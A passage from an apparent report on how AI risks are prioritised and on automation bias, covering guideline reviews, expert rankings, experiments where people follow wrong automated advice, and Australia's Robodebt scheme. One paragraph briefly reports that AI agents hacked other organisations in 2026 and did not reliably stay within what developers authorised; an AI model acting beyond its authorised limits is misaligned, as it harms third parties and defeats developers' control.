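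Jobin and colleagues' review of AI ethics guidelines gives some support to the complaint that guidelines encourage trust whether or not AI deserves it. Several guidelines, especially from companies, aimed to build public trust through education and awareness. Only one explicitly warned against trusting AI too much, so overtrust received almost no attention under that name.

*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022), a larger review that did look for reliability, examined 200 documents and found that 78% supported the principle of "Reliability/Safety/Security/Trustworthiness". It was the most common principle in companies' own documents, appearing in 87.5% of them. But the category is so broad that a document could count by promising only protection against hackers. Only 27% of the 200 documents offered any practical tools, and only 4.5% contained binding rules.

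Corrêa and colleagues also classified the documents by time horizon. About 2% dealt only with long-term dangers such as superintelligent AI, 47% dealt only with current problems, and the rest covered both. One person made all the final classifications, so the exact figures may be off, but guideline writers clearly weren't preoccupied with distant capabilities. They don't seem to have focused on failure either, since they mostly asked for transparency and fairness, which people can want even from a system that makes no mistakes. A review for the Council of Europe (2020) covered 116 documents and found growing agreement on the same five leading principles.

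Guideline writers may also have favoured problems they knew how to tackle. In 2014 reliability was among the three principles that the guidelines mentioned most, but by 2018 transparency had become the main topic. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that organisations could more easily show concern about transparency because researchers already had some techniques for making models easier to interpret.

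### Experts and companies

When experts rank AI risks, they put capability well ahead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts rate something anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their ratings. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from 1 to 5 on how severe the harm from each would be over the next five years if nobody took additional precautions.

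In the companion study *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues checked which of the same 24 risks large companies publicly acknowledge. They collected 539 documents from 200 companies, including the 100 largest in the world by market value.

| Risk | Experts' severity ranking, out of 24 | Largest 100 companies that acknowledge it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Joint 1st | 4% |
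| Competition between developers or states | Joint 1st | 0% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Joint 1st | 35% |
| Concentration of power | 4th | 0% |
| False information | 5th | 16% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 20th | 6% |

The experts' fifth choice, false information, concerns failure because it covers systems that mislead people by accident. The other four mostly concern what AI can do or what people will do to get it. Overreliance ranked 20th by severity but eighth when every expert picked the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues think the severity scale may have missed part of what worried the experts. The rankings may also differ because experts rated severity only for risks they knew well but could pick any risk as a top concern.

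The scale is also weighted towards the largest disasters, as its top level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The Dutch state's payments to recognised victims of the childcare benefits affair come to about €1.7 billion, so it would take around 50 such affairs to reach the top level on financial losses alone. A ranking like this can put overreliance near the bottom even if it is doing serious harm in many countries, because the harm is spread across smaller cases.

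"Overreliance" in these studies is also narrower than overtrust, and mostly covers users who become dependent on AI or treat it as a person. A welfare department that runs an untested fraud score on every claimant would fit better under "capability and robustness", which covers systems that don't perform reliably. Among the 100 largest companies, 18% acknowledged that risk.

The companies acknowledged discrimination most often, at 41%, and 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues found no correlation between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies mentioned it. Companies often mentioned criminals using working AI for cyberattacks and fraud. They were less likely to mention that AI might fail, and hardly ever mentioned that it might develop dangerous abilities of its own. Even among the 13 companies that build general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination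 but only two acknowledged that AI might act against people's goals.

These documents show what companies are willing to say in public, which may differ from what worries them. A company can manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose one to look responsible. It has an obvious reason to warn investors about criminals and to say less about whether its own products work. The sample also leaves out some of the most important AI developers because they aren't listed on a stock exchange.

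### The press

Newspapers wrote far more about AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that language about risk and danger took up a growing share of the coverage. The researchers also read the danger-related sentences and found that journalists had moved away from describing AI as a solution to other problems. They don't claim to have shown what caused the change. The timing suggests that a more capable product attracted the attention, but stories about danger can concern either a chatbot that is too persuasive or one that gives bad medical advice.

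*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* compares news coverage of AI risks in six countries, including the United States, India and South Africa. Journalists in different countries emphasised different risks, as did left-leaning and right-leaning outlets within the United States. Overall, they wrote more about socioeconomic and environmental risks than about risks in how people interact with AI, the category that normally includes overreliance. But a story about a family that lost its benefits because of a faulty score could count as socioeconomic, so these categories may obscure some of the coverage of such failures.

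The list of incidents that Raji and co-authors used gives a rough idea of how much attention there was before ChatGPT. About a third of the cases journalists contributed were failures that caused harm, so journalists weren't ignoring broken systems. But the list doesn't record how many readers each story reached, and one front-page story about human extinction may get more attention than 20 reports on tenant screening.

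### Whether dramatic fears crowd out present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Many critics of AI agreed that talk of extinction distracted people from harms already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

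The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part in more than one. Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, the third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

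Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much impact they would have. The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If these headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen.

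| What participants rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
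| Impact if they happened | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many will produce some striking results by luck, so they adjusted the P-values upwards. A result is usually considered significant if its P-value is below 0.05.

Only one of the seven effects was a fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have less impact, but the result just missed significance after the adjustment. The effect didn't appear in the larger third experiment. If we work backwards from the unadjusted P-value there, the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a slight distraction is possible but a large one is unlikely. In all four groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential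 ones, and more likely to do so.

This is good evidence about how members of the public respond to a few headlines, but much weaker evidence about legislators, funders and editors, because participants could rate every risk highly without having to choose between them. Suppose a parliamentary committee has ten days for hearings on AI. Its members may sincerely rate biased benefit systems and human extinction at nine out of ten each, and still spend eight of the ten days on extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. The immediate harms in the experiments also included job losses and misinformation, so even a clear result wouldn't show what happens to concern about systems that don't work.

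The evidence on institutions is thinner. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the claim that talk of extinction distracts from immediate concerns, because attention to those concerns hasn't fallen since such talk began, and in some cases has grown. For example, in 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year.

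But attention to a problem can grow even while other problems draw attention away from it. If a newspaper goes from 100 AI stories a month to 500, and its stories about faulty decision systems go from 20 to 50, it is covering those systems more, but their share of its AI coverage has halved. Critics and defenders of the distraction claim could each cite these figures. Settling the argument would require knowing how many stories about faulty systems the newspaper would have run if nobody had been talking about extinction.

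In at least one clear case, a public body with limited space chose to cover frontier risks over present harms. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of their international report to frontier risks, which is a reasonable division of work if somebody else is covering present harms.

### What prompted new rules

Most of the documents that Corrêa and colleagues studied came out between 2017 and 2019, and the researchers suggest that three scandals may have contributed. ProPublica published its report on COMPAS in 2016. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and it emerged that Cambridge Analytica had used people's data without their consent to target political advertising. The first two scandals involved systems that made mistakes. The third alarmed people partly because they believed the company's claims about voter profiling, much as an overtrusting customer would, although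 its product hardly worked.

The European Union's AI Act came from both kinds of concern. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The draft included checks on products before sale, but Raji and co-authors cite critics who thought the main dangers it addressed, such as manipulative systems and social scoring, "border on the fantastical". After ChatGPT's release, legislators added rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable ones.

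Forecasts of capability had a more obvious influence in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. In May, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement saying the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in Hoes and Gilardi). The British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, and three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential danger. The organisers said other international and domestic bodies were already working on bias and misinformation.

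President Biden signed an executive order on AI a few days before the summit. It followed the same months of alarm about future systems, but it also covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses. This suggests that the alarm didn't crowd out concern for present harms. The alarm may have given officials an opportunity to act on problems they already cared about. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so its protections didn't last long.

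In 2026 public bodies were still responding to failures, mostly one at a time. England's exams regulator fined Cambridge English for its marking errors, and the Dutch government tried to speed up compensation for the childcare benefits affair. The head of Anthropic called for the whole industry to slow down because AI agents had hacked other organisations that year. In these few examples, action against the organisation responsible for a failure came after people had been harmed, whereas alarm about what AI systems could do prompted proposals for a whole class of them.

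The agent incidents, however, raise a worry about both capability and failure. The worry would go away if the agents couldn't hack anything, or if they reliably did only what their developers had authorised. A developer that gives a capable agent more freedom than its tests justify is overtrusting it, just as a department overtrusts a fraud score it buys untested.

### Measuring attention properly

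To find out which kind of concern gets more attention, a researcher could take a random sample of bills, parliamentary questions and news stories, and have several coders answer the two questions about capability and failure for each one. The coders would need one option for concerns that fit both descriptions and another for those that fit neither. The best measures would be scarce resources, such as hearing time or grant money, because they show what people gave up to deal with a problem. The researcher could then compare the months before and after spring 2023 to see whether faulty systems took up a smaller share of stories and hearings.

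Even this study wouldn't show whether attention goes to the systems that fail most, because nobody has measured how often most systems fail. For example, experts never agreed on an error rate for the voice checks used to revoke students' visas, so nobody can say whether that scandal got too much attention or too little.

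## Experiments on whether people follow wrong advice

Welfare offices don't know how many of a system's outputs are wrong, so they can't tell how often staff follow wrong ones. Experimenters can measure this by planting the errors themselves. In some experiments most people followed wrong advice, while in others about nine in ten ignored advice that conflicted with what they could read for themselves. Much of the difference seems to depend on how easily people could check the advice.

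### Gauges nobody looked at

In the best-known experiment, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simplified flight simulator. Each student flew eight flights of about eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a moving target centred and pressing the right button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and which button to press. The researchers warned this group that the aid could make mistakes but said the gauges and map were always correct.

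The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives these results as 41% and 3%. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, and almost a quarter of these students followed all six.

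Yet the aid made the students better at the job overall. Those who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who didn't. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. If students had behaved the same way however often the aid failed, it would have stopped being useful once it got about one event in five wrong. That calculation treats every event as equally important, but in a real cockpit missing one fire could matter more than missing many routine button presses.

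Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, although they said on a questionnaire afterwards that the alert alone wasn't enough evidence. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming signs that weren't there. A manager who asks caseworkers whether they checked the file before stopping a payment may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

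In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that those working with a co-pilot made as many errors as those flying alone. Students told that they must check every instruction did no better than the rest. Those who learned about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they were no better at noticing events the aid had missed. A warning may make people question the instructions they see, but it gives them no cue to look for a problem when the aid shows nothing.

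### Evidence in plain view

The students in the simulator may have read the gauges and disbelieved them, or they may never have looked. To find out, Skitka gave 70 other students a written problem in which nobody could overlook the contrary evidence. They imagined smelling smoke while flying a twin-engine plane. The computer indicated that the first engine was on fire, but the gauges showed that the second one was failing. In each question, she gave them different figures for the reliability of each source and asked which engine they would turn off.

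On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. People mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. Another 69 students, who answered similar questions about a car, averaged −0.01. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had acted before checking. This fits what Jovchevski and colleagues call the weak form of automation bias, in which people could easily check the contrary evidence but don't. However, a written question that states both error rates is close to an arithmetic exercise, and real users rarely know those rates.

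Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, ran the main test of automation bias in public administration and didn't find it. Participants in the Netherlands imagined sitting on a school board that had to let one of three teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's written assessment and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her performance. Half the participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and half that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide which to believe.

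| Participants | Dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, when an algorithm produced it | The same, when consultants produced it |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The researchers had expected people to follow the algorithm more often than they followed the consultants. The first two studies found no significant difference, and the civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often. In the first two studies combined, 10.5% of people followed the consultants. The results are compatible with a true figure of about 8% to 15% for the algorithm, so there could be a small preference either way but not a large one.

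The civil servants answered the survey in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits affair. A third of them mentioned the affair when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among those who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between the algorithm and the consultants was smaller and no longer significant.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested whether people follow a score more readily when it matches a stereotype. In the second study, they gave the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname for some participants and a Dutch one for others. Overall, participants dismissed her 12.3% of the time if her name was Moroccan and 8.6% if it was Dutch, a difference that was significant only on a one-sided test planned in advance. The rates were 12.9% and 6.2% when consultants produced the score, and 11.6% and 10.6%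 when an algorithm did, but the two gaps didn't differ significantly. The civil servants showed the reverse of the overall pattern, dismissing the Moroccan-Dutch teacher 5.0% of the time and the Dutch one 8.3%. Neither study found that an algorithm made people more willing to act on prejudice.

These null results are good evidence that people don't defer to a number just because a computer produced it. They are weaker evidence about whether people follow wrong advice, because nothing in the experiment showed that the score was wrong. Participants had read that the score predicted teachers' performance with 95% accuracy. If they believed this, the nine in ten who ignored the score may have trusted the algorithm too little. Participants also had both pieces of evidence in one small table and only one decision to make, which made a conflict easy to notice.

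### When checking takes skill

Radiologists who disagree with a computer have a harder time checking its advice, because the contrary evidence is in the image and interpreting the image is the difficult part of their job. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on the standard scale for how suspicious it looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

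| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody in the experiment read the mammograms without suggestions, so the drop in accuracy combines the harm of a wrong suggestion with the loss of a right one. Many people nevertheless cite these figures as the harm done by wrong advice. If an inexperienced radiologist would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly alone, wrong suggestions lowered her accuracy by about 40 percentage points, but by only about ten if she would have rated 30% correctly because neighbouring categories are hard to tell apart.

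*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* compared how nine readers assessed 20 scans of brain arteries with and without AI. They were looking for aneurysms, which are bulges that can burst. On scans where the AI marked something harmless as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without AI and 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the lack of change among the very experienced readers may be due to chance.

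A larger simulated study of 223 health professionals also measured their accuracy without AI advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice, while correct advice made them far more accurate.

### Doctors and language models

Language models give doctors a diagnosis and an argument for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations available to one group and into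 none of those available to the other.

Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning. Doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). The share of cases in which the doctor's first-choice diagnosis was right was 18 points lower in the group with flawed advice. That group's averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, doctors lost an average of about 28 points of reasoning score on each case with a planted error.

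That is a large effect for doctors who had just learned to be critical of AI and didn't have to use it. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT. But like the mammogram study, the trial had no unaided scores for comparison, because every doctor could get AI advice. The trial was also small, and half the advice in the flawed group was deliberately wrong, which would be an extraordinary error rate for a product that doctors had reason to keep using.

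*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors in three of the six cases. Doctors who saw on-screen accuracy warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't. Both groups saw the errors, so the trial can't show how much harm the errors did.

Doctors in ordinary clinics may behave differently. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some doctors received material prepared by a chatbot before they saw a patient. Copying from it should have made their notes look different from other doctors' notes, but a classifier did little better than chance at telling the two sets apart, so wholesale copying is unlikely. However, the notes would also look the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, and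 the researchers planted no errors, so the trial doesn't show how doctors would respond to a wrong diagnosis.

### After seeing the system fail

In forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people trusted a system less after watching it fail, as they should. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) found the opposite in a building filling with artificial smoke. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which first led each participant to a meeting room. For some participants, it went into the wrong room and drove in circles on the way. When the smoke alarm went off and participants opened the door, the robot was pointing them towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

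Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which all 26 people followed a robot during a simulated emergency, although half had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. In follow-up tests, some people followed the robot's directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture. The researchers suggest that the robot had become an authority figure to people under time pressure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had refused to trust a robot that had made mistakes.

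Following the robot in the main experiment wasn't clearly a mistake, however, because it pointed to a real exit. Its earlier trouble finding a meeting room was only weak evidence that it didn't know the way out of the building. The participants, mostly students, may also have assumed that a university wouldn't put them in danger. The experiment had no comparison group that a human guide had first led astray, so it can't show that people forgave the robot because it was a machine. The trial in which the robot directed people to a dark room is better evidence of overtrust, since they could see that it was a bad place to go.

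### When the pair does worse than the better partner

People can also make poor use of a good system without deferring to it too much. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, which wasn't a significant difference. It also reports that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

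*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever partner was better. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while results were more favourable for creating content, such as writing text. Adding the AI usually helped when people were better than the AI, but adding people usually made results worse when the AI was better.

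Some simple algebra shows why. Let *a* be the share of the software's outputs that are right, *c* the share of its wrong outputs that the person corrects, and *o* the share of its right outputs that she spoils by overruling them. The accuracy of the pair is then

*a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

This is higher than *a*, the accuracy of the software alone, only if

*c* / *o* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

If software is right 90% of the time, a reviewer improves on its accuracy only if the share of wrong outputs she corrects is more than nine times the share of right outputs she makes wrong. If the software is right 98% of the time, the ratio has to be above 49. A reviewer who is better at the task than the software may be able to tell which outputs are wrong, but one who is worse will often overrule correct ones.

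The students in Skitka's simulator did slightly better than if they had always followed the aid. They responded correctly to 47% of the 12 events that the aid got wrong and failed on 5.6% of the 88 it got right. This gave them 88.7 correct responses out of 100, compared with 88 for always following the aid. With an aid that was right 88% of the time, the first percentage had to be more than 7.3 times the second for the students to do better than the aid, and it was about 8.3 times.

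Averages like these treat all errors as equal, but an agency may have reason to weigh some more heavily. A reviewer who holds up ten correct approvals by asking for another document, but prevents one family from losing its home, may be worth employing even though the reviewer and software together are less accurate than the software alone. The meta-analysis also covers experiments published only up to mid-2023, before most of the language models that professionals now use. Because software has generally improved more than people have, the ratio a reviewer has to reach has probably gone up.

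### Belief, effort and blame

People may follow wrong advice because they think the system is more reliable than it is. If so, showing them its true error rate should make them defer less. Skitka's correlations fit this explanation, since students who made fewer errors tended to think the aid failed more often, although the text of her report describes the opposite relationship. But the students as a group underestimated the aid's reliability and still obeyed most of its wrong instructions, so overestimating reliability can't be the whole explanation.

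The wish to save effort explains that behaviour better. Someone can think an aid is mediocre and still not check it, especially while tracking a moving target. If people defer to save effort, they should defer less when the contrary evidence is in front of them and more when it is hard to find or interpret. The experiments roughly fit this pattern. The preference for the computer disappeared in Skitka's written problems and didn't appear in the Dutch studies. Radiologists and doctors, who had to work out the contrary evidence for themselves, often accepted wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also cites evidence that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify.

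But these experiments differ in many ways besides effort. A reader who can't interpret a scan may accept a suggestion because she reasonably thinks the software is more likely to be right than she is, not because she is lazy. Inexperienced radiologists had especially good grounds for thinking so after seeing ten correct suggestions in a row. To separate effort from belief, an experimenter could tell all participants the same error rate and vary only how many clicks it takes to open the contrary evidence.

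The third explanation is that people follow the system to avoid blame. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite the idea of a "moral buffer", meaning that people feel less responsible for a decision when a machine seems to be in charge. Skitka's students made more errors if they felt the aid let them offload responsibility. If this explanation is right, people will defer most where overruling the system would expose them to criticism. If a caseworker's manager would criticise her nine times as harshly for wrongly overruling a score as for wrongly following it, she is safest following it unless she is more than 90% sure it is wrong. She may therefore follow the score even if she has read the payslips and believes the claimant is honest.

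There is little laboratory evidence on how accountability affects whether people follow wrong automated advice. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked more often and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. In another experiment, Dutch civil servants were less willing than the general public to follow an algorithm. After the childcare benefits affair, they had reason to fear blame for trusting one, which may explain their reluctance. They may also have concluded from the affair that such algorithms are unreliable, and the experiment can't separate these motives.

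Experience helps with only some of these problems. An expert radiologist can judge an image faster and with more confidence, which helps with both effort and belief, and the experts in both scan studies did better than the novices. Experience doesn't help a pilot who can read an engine gauge but doesn't look at it. None of these experiments changed people's workload while keeping everything else the same, so they provide only limited evidence about how a clerk with three hundred files would behave. The effort explanation suggests that she will check less, and the evacuation experiment suggests that hurry may make people follow a system they have just seen fail.

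Fluent language may also make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The Pakistani trial didn't test it, because all its doctors received advice in the same kind of prose. A direct test would give two groups of doctors the same wrong diagnosis, but give only one group a persuasive explanation for it. The experiments on political persuasion give some reason to expect an effect, since participants were very bad at noticing when an AI made false claims. But a bad explanation could also help a doctor who knows the subject notice the error.

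### From the laboratory to the office

Errors are far more common in these experiments than in most working systems. Skitka's aid mishandled 12% of events, the mammogram suggestions were wrong in 30% of the main set, and ChatGPT's recommendations contained planted errors in half the cases. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer, while radiologists in the German screening study found about six cancers per thousand women. Researchers choose such mixtures because they would otherwise need thousands of cases to see a few errors.

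A caseworker who handles ten files a day with a system that is wrong 1% of the time will see an error about once every two weeks. Because errors are so rare, she will probably get too little practice to catch many of them, but deferring to the system will also do less harm in total. She will be right in 99% of cases if she always follows it, and could easily do worse by trying to improve on it. Deferring may therefore be sensible for her, even though the agency employs her to catch the 1%. This makes the experiments a poor guide to how many people wrong advice will harm in a given office, but a better one to how far the agency can rely on her to notice errors.

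Slow feedback makes this worse. A student in the simulator could see at once whether a gauge was in the red, but the caseworker may learn that a claimant was honest only after an appeal a year later, if at all. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants lost confidence in a model because they saw its mistakes beside the right answers. The caseworker will rarely see that comparison, so she could trust a bad score or distrust a good one for years.

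Most participants could also disagree with the system without extra work or scrutiny. The radiologists didn't have to justify rejecting a suggestion in writing, and nobody counted how often they rejected one. Staff at the Allegheny child-welfare hotline had to ask a supervisor and sometimes still overruled wrong scores, but they had information that the software lacked. An official who has only the same file as the software, and must explain every disagreement, has less to gain from reading it carefully than anyone in these experiments.

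The Dutch studies come closest to the work of a public official, and their results are the most reassuring. They shouldn't be applied to every public office, though, because the written assessment was next to the score and anyone could understand it. In a benefits office, the payslip that clears a claimant may be in another database, or she may never have sent it because nobody asked. If the evidence isn't in the file, a caseworker who follows the score isn't showing automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues define it, and reading the file more carefully wouldn't help the claimant. An agency could test its own staff by adding invented files with known errors to their ordinary work, without telling them which files are invented.

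## Four deployed systems trusted beyond the evidence

Errors in deployed systems come to light slowly, through lawsuits, audits and independent tests. The Australian government pursued welfare recipients for false debts that software had calculated. Michigan used software that wrongly flagged tens of thousands of unemployed people for fraud. American hospitals adopted a sepsis alarm that missed two-thirds of cases in an independent test. American police have arrested people after facial recognition software matched them to suspects they merely resembled.

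Some of the people who relied on these systems were mistaken about how well the software worked. Others seem to have known better, or not to have cared, and relied on it anyway because its mistakes did them little harm.

### Robodebt

Australian benefits for people of working age depend on what they earn each fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services used tax records to look for people who had under-reported their income and been overpaid, in a scheme Australians came to call Robodebt. It led to a Royal Commission, a powerful kind of public inquiry, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview.

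The tax office knew how much an employer had paid someone in total, but not in which fortnights. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a later investigation of officials involved, the software divided this total evenly among the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each one. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported their income and invited them to prove otherwise. If they couldn't, it demanded repayment.

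A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lose her job, and spend the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits.

| | Each fortnight in work | Each fortnight on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| What she really earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

She truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the software treats each of those 13 reports as A$1,000 too low. Suppose, for simplicity, that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and a person loses 50 cents of it for every dollar she earns above A$200. Someone earning A$1,000 would then get only A$200, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$400 for each report. Although she owes nothing, she gets a bill for A$5,200, to which the department could add a 10% penalty.

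The software would have calculated this correctly if her employer had given the exact dates of her job, because it would have spread the A$26,000 over only the 13 fortnights she worked. But employers had to give only the financial year. Averaging also tends to go wrong for the people who most need the benefits, because anyone whose earnings vary has some fortnights below her average, and she is most likely to claim in those. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed government data for the Royal Commission, found that almost nobody with earnings had completely stable ones, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

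The department had compared tax and benefit records for years, but had treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year, staff picked the roughly 20,000 files that seemed most likely to involve large overpayments, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked their employers for details. The new scheme was to run 866,857 checks covering three financial years, about 14 times as many per year, with as few staff as possible. It treated a mismatch as grounds to demand money unless the recipient could disprove the overpayment.

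The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, a separate department responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The 2015 Cabinet proposal didn't mention averaging and falsely said that the way the government assessed income wouldn't change. Officials ran a pilot that year but didn't properly evaluate it before launching the full online system in September 2016.

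The pilot had at least shown that only about 40% of people got in touch. If the other 60% had stayed silent in the full scheme too, about 520,000 of the planned checks would have been decided by averaging. Some people had moved house and never saw the letter. Others had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had said they needed to keep them for only six months. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online.

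By the end of 2016, critics were saying publicly that the debts were often wrong and possibly unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme followed the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The scheme continued for more than two years after the Ombudsman's conclusion. In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging broke social security law, and two months later the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone.

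*Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee's report, estimates that the department raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. Nobody knows how many owed nothing, and some had probably under-reported their income. Averaging couldn't distinguish these people from the rest, so the government cancelled every debt that relied on averaging. The inquiry also found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*.

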